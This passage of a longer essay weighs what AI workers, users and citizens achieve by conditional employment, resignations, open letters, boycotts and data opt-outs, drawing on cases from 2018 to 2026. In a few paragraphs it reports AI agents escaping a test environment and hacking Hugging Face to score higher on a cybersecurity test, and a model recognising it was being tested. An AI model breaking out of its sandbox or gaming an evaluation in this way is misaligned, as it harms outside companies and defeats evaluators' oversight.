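A third group accepts the work but sets limits on it. Matuschak (2023), in *Ethics of AI-based invention*, wondered whether to design reading software that uses large language models. An acquaintance told him, "you're just not that important". Matuschak thought this was basically right about his direct effect, but noted that young designers copy his work and investors fund the copies. He therefore promised to avoid hype and not to share anything until he was confident its benefits were large enough. He also ruled out any application likely to put people directly out of work until governments offered them better protection. He admitted that this would keep him from working on self-driving cars, even though many people die in road accidents.

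Matuschak can keep such promises more easily than an employee can, because he decides what he builds. An employee can usually control only what she says and when she leaves. Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval to publish anything specifically about his work there, but could otherwise write freely in his own name. If he can't do the public writing he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. He also plans to live so that he can afford to leave even if his shares in the company lose their value.

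80,000 Hours gives similar advice. It tells people to keep savings and friends outside the company, and to notice if their job changes, since some companies have encouraged applicants for safety jobs to try other work. It also warns about "golden handcuffs", pay that rises the longer an employee stays, which can keep her there after she thinks she should leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing employees to promise not to criticise it. Anyone who wants to be able to leave and explain why should therefore read the contract before joining.

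Conditions like these are useful only if the employee can tell when the company has broken them. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and a reader asked him what would make that a good idea. The question matters because circumstances change quickly. About three months after he started work in November 2025, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. An employee who promises herself that she will leave if the company becomes reckless can decide each time that the latest change isn't quite reckless. If she promises instead to leave if the company releases a model that has failed a particular safety test, she would find it harder to explain away a reason to go.

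Conditions also have more force when the person who sets them is hard to replace. A company loses little if an ordinary engineer quits, but it may change its plans to keep the specialist. This gives her a better argument for joining on conditions than for joining because somebody else would do the work. Her complicity depends largely on whether she would really quit once the project stopped meeting her conditions, because if she would stay anyway, she takes part in it just as her colleagues do.

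### Judging one's own replacement

Every version of the calculation requires a person to estimate what would happen if she turned the job down, often while she is considering a generous offer. It is tempting to assume that an equally skilled engineer would take her place and do the same harm, but that nobody else would care enough to do the same good.

The effect on the sum can be large, and both of the following mistakes make the job look better than it is. If the specialist wrongly thinks that her refusal removes only a quarter of a job, she will expect refusing to prevent 475 units of harm when it would really prevent 883. If the safety researcher thinks her replacement would prevent 10 units instead of 40, she will expect to do 42.5 units of good when she will really do 20.

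A similar mistake is to dismiss one's own work as a tiny part of a huge field. 80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021. The adviser argued that one more person adds only a six-thousandth to the field and could learn things there that would be much more valuable for safety later. But a six-thousandth of a great harm can still be large. If the field had a one in a hundred chance of killing eight billion people, an equal share for each author would be about 13,000 expected deaths. As before, a share isn't the same as the difference one person makes. Replacement would reduce the figure, but it would have to do so enormously to make the figure negligible. 80,000 Hours doesn't completely reject the adviser's argument, but is wary of it because people could use it to justify unethical acts.

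A financial stake makes honest estimates harder. In a comment on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why Carlsmith was comfortable taking shares in Anthropic when his work might lead him to conclude that further training or release was unsafe. The reader thought that someone in such a job should not stand to lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith had acknowledged some continuing risk that his finances would distort his judgment. Being prepared for the shares to lose their value reduces that risk, but less than not owning them would.

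Advisers can have ties to the industry too. 80,000 Hours discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president. Its advice is often critical of AI companies, and this tie doesn't make it wrong, but a person deciding whether to take a job should also ask people with no such connection.

She can check some of her assumptions directly. Before she hears what the job pays, she could write down how much harm and good she expects to do, comparing herself with the same hypothetical replacement in both estimates. She could also ask how long the post has been open and how many other candidates could do it. George had only the word of the older chemist, who wanted him to take the job.

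## What refusals, resignations and open letters by AI workers have changed

A worker who wonders whether refusing would achieve anything can look at what happened when others refused. For each case, we need to know what followed and how much of it would probably have happened without the protest. The second can only be estimated, but a company's earlier plans can indicate what it already intended to do, and the order of events can rule out some explanations.

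### Google and Project Maven

In 2017, Google began helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. In April 2018, more than 3,000 employees sent the chief executive a letter asking him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About 4,000 employees eventually signed, roughly one in twenty of the workforce, and Gizmodo reported that about a dozen people had resigned. In June, Google announced that it would let the contract lapse the following year. A week later, it published a set of AI principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

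Without the protest, Google would almost certainly have renewed its Maven contract. The contract was small, but internal emails that reporters obtained show that managers hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. The protest probably had much less effect on what the Pentagon got, because other companies, including Palantir, took up the work, and Maven grew into a system that American forces use widely.

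In October 2018, Google withdrew from the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles, though it also lacked some required security certifications. In February 2025, less than seven years after making its pledge on weapons, it dropped the pledge, arguing that democracies should lead in AI at a time of global competition.

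In 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified military work. Dennis (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* that the terms exclude domestic mass surveillance, as well as autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". Several scientists and engineers at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, resigned in protest. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, said Google's oversight wasn't good enough for military and classified settings. But the Pentagon has also cleared OpenAI, SpaceX/xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia to deploy models on its classified networks, so it could get similar tools elsewhere if Google pulled out.

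Sofia Liguori, who also resigned, had spent three years using AI to help electrical grids route power, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. Her departure therefore took an engineer away from power grids and didn't change the military work. Under the last section's replacement calculation, she gets almost no credit for preventing harm. Her resignation could affect the contracts only by influencing people who hear her reasons. But she also said that she couldn't in good faith promote AI as a benefit to humanity while her company did this work, which is a reason to leave even if her resignation influences no one.

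Liguori had tried other methods first. In February 2026, she helped organise a demonstration outside DeepMind's London office. In April, the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, she began using sick leave and holiday to stop working. She now thinks petitions weren't enough and that she and her colleagues should have gone on strike.

It isn't clear why Google yielded to the 2018 protest but apparently not to the later ones. Google may have more to lose by refusing military work now that so many rivals sell to the Pentagon. Staff may also have become more cautious after Google fired employees in 2024 for protesting against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. We can't tell from two episodes at one company which of these matters more.

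### When most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been "consistently candid" with it. By Monday, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Within two days, Altman had his job back and most of the directors who had dismissed him had agreed to leave the board.

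Investors were also pressing the board. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and other investors wanted him back too. Altman might have returned without the staff's letter, but it probably made his return much more likely, because the directors would have had almost no company left to run if they had held out against it.

A threat like this is powerful because a company can't replace everyone at once. Suppose it can fill up to *h* vacancies a month. If *n* people leave together, the number of empty posts falls steadily from *n* to zero over *n*/*h* months, so

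work lost = ½ × *n* × (*n*/*h*) = *n*²/(2*h*) worker-months.

If the hiring rate *h* is 20, a company loses 0.025 months of work, less than a day, when one researcher leaves alone. If 500 leave together, it loses 6,250 months, or 12.5 months per departure. Each departure causes 500 times as much lost work because the other 499 people have left too. The hiring rate is invented, and a company would usually need longer to replace even one skilled researcher, but the reason for acting together doesn't depend on the exact figure.

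This kind of threat is less useful to people who want the work to stop, since OpenAI's staff were offering to do it at Microsoft instead. They also had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors they drove out belonged to a non-profit board whose purpose was to put the company's mission before its profits. The episode is good evidence that AI workers have power when they act together, but not that they will use it to make AI safer.

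### One man's refusal to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting AI progress, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign exit papers that would have barred him from ever criticising the company, even though refusing put the shares he had already earned at risk. He estimated that those shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

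Vox reported on the terms in May. Within about a week, OpenAI had promised not to take back anyone's vested shares and had released most former employees from their promises to stay silent. Kokotajlo kept his shares.

Altman said that the company had already been fixing its exit papers for about a month. Even if that is true, the work began around the time Kokotajlo refused, and OpenAI probably would not have released people who had already signed if nobody had complained in public. Kokotajlo seems to have made a larger difference than most people who act alone. An employer can replace a researcher, but that doesn't take back what the researcher has told the public.

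In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published a letter asking for a right to warn the public. The Hill reported that they wanted companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to support "a culture of open criticism".

In September 2025, California passed a law that protects whistleblowers at frontier AI companies if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report dangers internally. The law's author had already introduced an AI safety bill in February 2024, before Kokotajlo left OpenAI, so California would probably have considered new rules anyway. But the dispute over exit papers may have made it easier to argue for protecting whistleblowers.

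None of this changed which models OpenAI built, and it hasn't ended disputes about how the company treats critics. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team who had been involved in investigating a hacking incident. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissals, and that OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement.

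### The July letter and the hacking incident

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development as a whole. A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories.

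Company leaders backed this letter, so it was hardly a protest against employers, as the Google letter of 2018 had been. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording. The newsletter writer Zvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it by the next day.

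The signatories didn't ask any company to stop work, and they didn't promise to stop their own. They could sign and keep working, like Sinnott-Armstrong's Sunday driver, who campaigns for a law against what he is doing. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, since they said each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. But it makes the letter weak evidence of what they would give up.

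The letter also came after a summer of alarming events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development |
| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies |
| 28 July | AI workers publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic |
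| 12 September | Amodei publishes an essay calling for slower progress |
| 29 September | President Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary accord |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that outside evaluators have employee-level access |

The July hacking incident explains OpenAI's pause in training better than the letter does. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reports Altman saying that this was the first breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause training. The report appeared only two days after the letter.

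*Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. Here too, the model's capabilities prompted the decision. The pause didn't settle whether Astra was safe. Rodriguez says that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell, partly because the model often recognised that it was being tested, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

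If nobody had signed the letter, Anthropic would still have made its call in June and OpenAI would still have had to explain a breach. The letter probably contributed most by showing people in rival companies that they agreed. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Common knowledge could matter a good deal if each company keeps going mainly because it expects the others to, but it doesn't remove the temptation to keep going once the others have slowed down.

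### A resignation and an essay

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months. He had spent the previous years at OpenAI, and he worked at both companies on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. His post announcing the resignation had more than 115 million views by the next day.

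In the post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives in Turkish, Coxon accused both companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself and gambling with other people's lives. He said that people at Anthropic understand the risks but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must build the technology themselves. He asked researchers whether they should carry on quietly because it is happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions.

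Anthropic could presumably replace Coxon, a researcher who had been there for four months, so any large effect must have come from what he said. Giving up his Anthropic shares made him more believable, since he no longer gained if the company's value rose. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but Zvi's *AI #195* noted in November that he had pledged to donate his equity. Coxon also offered a different kind of evidence from Kokotajlo, who revealed terms that documents could confirm. Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety but was worried about what competition would lead it to do.

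Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon's warning was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

OpenAI's decision not to sell shares to the public in 2026 is harder to attribute. Altman told Fortune that growing concern about safety was the main reason. The Israeli newspaper Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) credits Coxon's post with helping to bring about the announcement, but leaves open whether OpenAI had planned the delay anyway. Anthropic, the company Coxon left, went ahead with its own share sale in November. If his resignation could stop a share sale, we would expect it to have stopped that one.

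Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He said he was convinced by AI's much faster progress since the summer, which came from AI helping to build its successors, and by the Hugging Face attack, which had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

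Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei's two reasons include neither the letter nor the resignation. He may have had grounds for not crediting a former employee who had just accused his company of gambling with people's lives. But Anthropic had been calling for a coordinated pause mechanism since June, and a commitment like this would be hard to plan in four days. Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would match it. He also said pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

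Coxon's resignation may have affected when Amodei's essay appeared and how people received it. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the resignation had already brought safety concerns into the mainstream, so the essay found a readier audience. The letter's influence is easier to see, because Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from its title and linked to it.

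Suppose Anthropic had an 80 per cent chance of making the pledge by the end of the year without Coxon's resignation, and a 90 per cent chance with it. In expectation, he would deserve credit for a tenth of the pledge, even if newspapers gave him all of it. These figures are invented, but a tenth of a useful safeguard at a leading AI company could still be a great deal for one person to achieve.

### What became of the pledges

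Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Even so, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that the accord Trump and six companies signed at the end of September recommended steps similar to outside evaluation. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but wouldn't give anyone a way to slow development.

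In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the evaluators can publish their findings without the company's approval, except for limited redactions. This is a real change because companies could previously influence outside reviews by restricting what evaluators saw or published.

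But in early December, Zvi argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implied. He thinks even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect and finds full access expensive and annoying. Evaluators may also lack the power to stop a danger they report.

There is less sign that the pace has slowed. In November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had new models out. Amodei had said that pacing doesn't mean halting progress, and companies may be taking more care than they otherwise would, but outsiders can't easily tell. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures that month on how its models' perplexity had improved during pretraining and urged other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so the figures might help outsiders judge how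 fast the most advanced models are improving. That would be a small step towards the tools requested in the July letter. Amodei was still outlining what a law might contain.

### What developers think they can do

Most AI workers don't resign in public or write open letters, and research on developers helps to explain why. For *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work in software and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether their industry should exist. Insecure jobs and employers' incentives limited what people could do, and even fairly powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns. Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers need collective power to act on ethical problems, as well as help noticing them.

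In another study from 2023, Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers. Many didn't think it was their job to answer the questions in responsible AI guidelines. Modern AI systems combine many components that pass from one team to another, so an engineer may not know how others will use what she builds, and may feel that someone later in the process is responsible for the consequences.

*Excuses, excuses* (2025) draws on such studies to argue that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their assigned role. This is closer to what Persson and Hedlund heard from influential insiders than to the narrow attitudes of the start-up developers described earlier. On this account, the problem is that companies treat developers as central to the business but marginal as moral agents. Developers have no strong professional community to examine their choices, and their workplaces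 often make it hard to act on their convictions.

If so, a letter may be useful even when management has already agreed to it, because it shows a worried engineer which colleagues share her concerns. But we should treat reports of powerlessness with some caution, because a person who says she can't change anything, though she may be right, may also believe it because it excuses her from trying.

### Acting alone and acting together

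A signature is a tiny contribution, like a pint in Drops of Water. The July letter would almost certainly have had the same effect with one name fewer. But people pay attention to round numbers, and the letter's website describes it as a statement from "over 1000 employees". Somebody who signed early, without knowing how many others would, had a small chance of deciding whether the total passed a thousand. A chief scientist's signature could matter much more, because rivals can learn from it what the company's leaders think.

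Large groups may also have to ask for less. In 2024, 13 people asked companies to give up a way of silencing critics, while in 2026 more than 1,100 asked a government to help develop tools that might one day slow AI development for everyone. Two letters are too few to establish that the milder request explains the difference in numbers, and the summer's incidents probably made people readier to sign. But organisers have to choose between a demand that would change a company's behaviour and one that most of its staff will sign.

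People who turn down a job can also influence the company they reject. In his November essay, Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for one of its responsible practices. Almost every time, he says, those companies became much more interested in the practice after a few candidates did this. If he is right, a refusal can do good even when the company quickly fills the post, because it changes what managers think they must offer.

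Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this. Zvi likes the effect but points out that candidates may mention the practice mainly to show Anthropic that they would fit in, which could mislead other companies about why people turn them down. The effect also doesn't help with practices that every company shares. Candidates who move from one frontier company to another can reward the more careful one, but they don't show any company that good engineers would stay out of frontier AI development altogether.

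### The cases that stay hidden

News reports are a poor guide to how often refusals work, because a refusal that changes something is more likely to make the news. Suppose 1,000 people refuse, and five of them change something. If the news covers about half of the successes but only one in a hundred of the failures, readers will hear of about 2.5 successes and 10 failures. They might conclude that one refusal in five works, when the true figure is one in two hundred.

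The public record can also understate workers' influence. If an engineer persuades her manager to drop a dangerous feature, neither has much reason to tell a journalist. Doing so would reveal that the company had considered the feature, and the engineer may want to keep her manager's trust. Such private objections could do more good than all the public resignations, but they are very hard to count. Researchers could learn more by interviewing people who left quietly or turned down offers, and by asking managers which objections changed their plans.

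Money and fear also hide some cases. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety left after years of work, and presumably after their shares had vested. People who would have left earlier may have waited or never left. Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, reports that the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October warned that their dismissals could have a "chilling" effect on other employees. Even in July, when senior executives were signing the same statement, 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to akrolsmir's copy.

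## What users and citizens can change about AI development

Most people will never be offered a job at an AI company, but more than a billion use ChatGPT every week, and each of them contributes something to AI development. Data centres use electricity to answer their requests, some users pay for a subscription, and AI companies may train future models on users' conversations. As citizens, people can also vote, protest and write to politicians to influence regulation of the industry.

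### The energy behind a prompt

In the most detailed measurement by a large AI company, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered the electricity used by Google's own machines, including cooling and the spare computers kept ready for busy periods. In May 2025, the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, less than nine seconds of television, and caused emissions equivalent to 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide. Burning a gallon of petrol emits about as much as 300,000 such prompts, and someone who sent 100 a day would take about eight years to send that many.

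The emissions figure credits Google for the clean electricity it buys. This credit lowers the estimate from 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, the average for the grids Google uses, to 94 grams. Without it, burning a gallon of gasoline produces the same emissions as only about 100,000 prompts. The 345-gram figure is probably better for judging the effect of one person's prompt, unless Google buys more clean power whenever people use Gemini more.

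Google's figure leaves out the energy used to train the model. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) includes a share of the energy used to develop models, and estimates 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. An American household would have to send over 400 of these a day to use 1 per cent more electricity. But the company has already trained the model before anyone writes to it, so a message adds to the energy used for training only if demand encourages the company to build the next one.

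The median is also a poor guide to the energy used by heavy users, particularly people who use agents, programs that carry out a task by calling a model repeatedly. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* gives the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather's account of eight weeks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts used about 170 kilowatt-hours, or 150 watt-hours each, about 600 times as much as the median Gemini prompt. At that rate, his use causes about 370 kilograms of carbon dioxide a year. That is not far below the 460 kilograms or so caused by someone who burns a gallon of gasoline on a pleasure drive every Sunday, like the driver philosophers have argued about since 2005.

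Hausfather's total could be anywhere from 70 to 330 kilowatt-hours. His logs recorded exactly how many tokens (pieces of text) the models processed, but he had to estimate the energy per token because Anthropic doesn't publish it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) confirms that agents use over a thousand times as many tokens on coding tasks as a model does in simpler exchanges. The difference in energy is smaller because an agent mostly rereads text it has already processed, which takes much less computation.

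In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates for different tasks and adjusted them to cover the same equipment. The table compares the results with a gallon of petrol, using the average American grid at 341 grams per kilowatt-hour.

| Request | Source | Watt-hours | Requests per gallon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 | 109,000 |
| Short chat answer | Bahi | 0.34 | 77,000 |
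| Free chatbot message, with a share of development | Ostrovsky | 0.6 | 43,500 |
| Answer from a model that reasons at length | Bahi | 4.7 | 5,600 |
| Short video clip | Bahi | 124 | 210 |
| Prompt to a coding agent | Skeptical Science | 150 | 170 |

Bahi also gives 150 watt-hours for a coding agent task, but this isn't independent confirmation, since Hausfather supplied most of the estimates for agents. The figure for reasoning is especially uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 34.

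If a billion people each use *E* watt-hours a day, they draw *E*/24 gigawatts on average. They would draw 0.14 gigawatts if each requested ten short chat answers a day, and over six gigawatts, about the output of six large nuclear reactors, if each ran one agent task a day. Total demand therefore depends much more on how many people start using agents than on whether chatbot users send fewer messages.

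One person's restraint may also save less than the table suggests. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* forecasts that a shortage of the memory used in AI chips will last until at least the end of 2027. While chips are scarce, a company can give the capacity one user frees to another customer or to its own researchers, which is leakage with a supply elasticity near zero. Over several years, lower demand should mean fewer new data centres, so lasting restraint probably saves more than skipping a prompt today. Hausfather recommends using smaller models for simple tasks, but he thinks clean electricity matters far more, since it would cut his footprint by about 90 per cent without his giving anything up.

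### What a cancelled subscription does

A $20-a-month subscription brings in $240 a year. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion in November 2026, so one subscription is about one two-hundred-millionth of the total. Reducing that revenue by 1 per cent would take roughly two million cancellations.

OpenAI also doesn't have to live on what its customers pay. Its third-quarter revenue was US$10 billion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*), and its operating loss was $10.9 billion (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026), so customers covered slightly less than half of what it spent. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to cover losses at that rate for about three years. Unlike a baker, who soon has to bake less bread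 after losing customers, OpenAI can carry on with its research using investors' money.

Investors could also strengthen the signal. OpenAI's latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, or 25 times its annualised revenue. If investors kept to that ratio, losing $240 in annual revenue would lower the company's value by $6,000. The lower valuation would affect its budget only when it sold shares. If it sold a 2 per cent stake, it would raise $120 less.

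Investors notice when growth stalls. According to Hindustan Times, they became more concerned about OpenAI's finances late in 2026, and the company cut back its funding round. But the main cause was the poor reception of a new model, GPT-6.2. Annualised revenue was about $12 billion, or nearly 20 per cent, below the company's internal outlook. The company would lose the same amount in a year if 50 million people cancelled a $20 monthly subscription.

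A protest is also hard to distinguish from ordinary cancellations. Market Business News' *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* describes a working paper based on American card payments, which estimates that only 20 to 45 per cent of paying customers stay with an AI provider for a year. Many protesters would therefore have left soon anyway. If customers leave at a steady rate and a fraction *R* remain after a year, then

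expected months left = 1/(1 − *R*^(1/12)).

This gives about 8 months if *R* is 0.2 and 15 or 16 months if it is 0.45, so a protester who never comes back costs the company between $160 and $310 in total.

Someone who stops using the free version of ChatGPT may even save OpenAI money, because the company no longer pays to answer her questions. Advertising in ChatGPT recently reached $3 billion in annualised revenue. Even if all of it came from the billion or so people who use ChatGPT without paying, that would be less than $3 per person a year.

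A customer who moves to another frontier AI company can reward better conduct, as can an engineer who changes employers. But if the customer wants less money to go into frontier AI, she has to stop paying for it altogether.

### Boycotts

In spring 2025, some users of the language-learning app Duolingo deleted it after its chief executive announced that the company would be "AI-first" and gradually stop using contractors for work AI could do. He later softened the message and told investors that the backlash had contributed to slower growth. Even so, the app had about 40 per cent more daily users that quarter than a year earlier.

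The QuitGPT campaign to boycott ChatGPT began in January 2026. The historian Rutger Bregman argued for it in a post quoted in *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*. He objected to a $25 million political donation by OpenAI's president and to immigration officers' use of a screening tool powered by ChatGPT. He thought OpenAI was vulnerable because it was spending $3 for every $1 it earned and because people could switch to another chatbot in seconds.

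The campaign grew quickly after OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at the end of February. By early March, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, it claimed 2.5 million signatures. But a signature doesn't necessarily mean a cancelled subscription. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* says an earlier total of 1.5 million included people who had only shared the message or registered on the website. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* reports that when the campaign's website claimed 700,000 participants, its organisers said only that tens of thousands had signed up to quit their subscriptions. If that meant 50,000 people, and the proportion stayed the same, 2.5 million signatures would represent about 180,000 cancellations. These would cost OpenAI $43 million a year, less than a thousandth of its November revenue.

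Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, cites independent estimates from the analytics company Sensor Tower that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295 per cent in a day on 28 February, and that on 2 March more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time. Yet ChatGPT's daily users in the United States were only 2 per cent below the previous week, and its worldwide daily users rose by 3 per cent on 2 March. The anger lasted beyond that weekend, and Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) reports that uninstalls in March were up 413 per cent on the year before.

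OpenAI kept growing despite the backlash. Its third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier, and it had slightly more paying customers than in the second quarter, though it might have grown faster without the boycott. Altman called the Pentagon contract "opportunistic and sloppy", so the backlash probably embarrassed the company more than it hurt its business. OpenAI remained one of the Pentagon's suppliers.

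The person who shared Bregman's post asked whether even a 5 per cent chance of harming or reforming OpenAI would justify some effort. That is a good argument for organising the boycott, which might not exist without its organisers, but a weaker one for joining after 2.5 million others, when one more person adds very little to that chance.

### Opting out of training

Many AI services let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, but often use them by default. Anthropic adopted this arrangement for consumers in 2025. Opting out generally affects only future training, not models the company has already trained, and the company still has to process each conversation to respond.

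One person's refusal to let a company train on their data makes almost no difference to what a model can do. Someone who writes 2,000 words a day produces about a million tokens a year, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion. The company can also learn much the same things from other users. A specialist who keeps correcting a chatbot's mistakes probably contributes more than most people, but her colleagues also use it and may make similar corrections.

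However, opting out can make a large difference to privacy. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got an early language model, GPT-2, to reproduce a real person's name, address and telephone number. Some of the passages they recovered had appeared in only one training document. If a model leaks a secret that only one person typed, that person could have prevented the leak by opting out. Protecting themselves and the people they write about is therefore a much better reason for users to opt out than slowing AI down.

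Users have more influence over training when they complain together. In August 2023, customers noticed that the terms of the video-call service Zoom seemed to let it train AI on their calls. Within about a week, Zoom rewrote the terms to rule this out. The change also protected customers who never look at their settings, which individual opt-outs could not have done.

### Protests and laws

A law can hold rival companies to the same limits, but a private agreement between them may be challenged in court. In 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the chatbots' developers for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development, according to Zakon.kz's *Пользователи ChatGPT, Claude, Grok и Gemini подали коллективный иск против разработчиков*. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов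 проти розробників ШІ* says they accuse the companies of replacing individual responsibility with collective limits. If the courts accepted this argument, the companies could still slow down separately, which they say competition prevents, but they would need a government's help to agree to slow down together.

The best evidence that ordinary people can influence legislators comes from outside AI. In an experiment published in 2015, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole arranged for constituents to call randomly chosen Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. If that took forty calls, each added 0.3 points on average. That is a far larger effect than a single vote has on a presidential election, though one legislator rarely decides whether a bill passes. An anti-bullying bill also has few opponents,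 while AI companies lobby hard against laws they dislike.

In August 2020, protesters in England got the government to abandon an algorithm that set exam grades. Exams had been cancelled because of Covid-19, so the exam regulator used a statistical formula, which lowered almost 40 per cent of the A-level grades that teachers had recommended. Students demonstrated, and the government restored the teachers' grades four days after the results came out. Ministers had just insisted that they would keep the formula, and they would probably have done so if nobody had complained.

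Megan Garcia influenced a law on chatbots. Her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. She sued the company and supported a California bill that requires chatbot services like Character.AI's to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and later that month Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Regulators and other families were also putting pressure on the company, so Garcia deserves only part of the credit. On the day Newsom signed the bill, he vetoed a stricter one, opposed by technology companies, that aimed to protect children from harmful chatbots.

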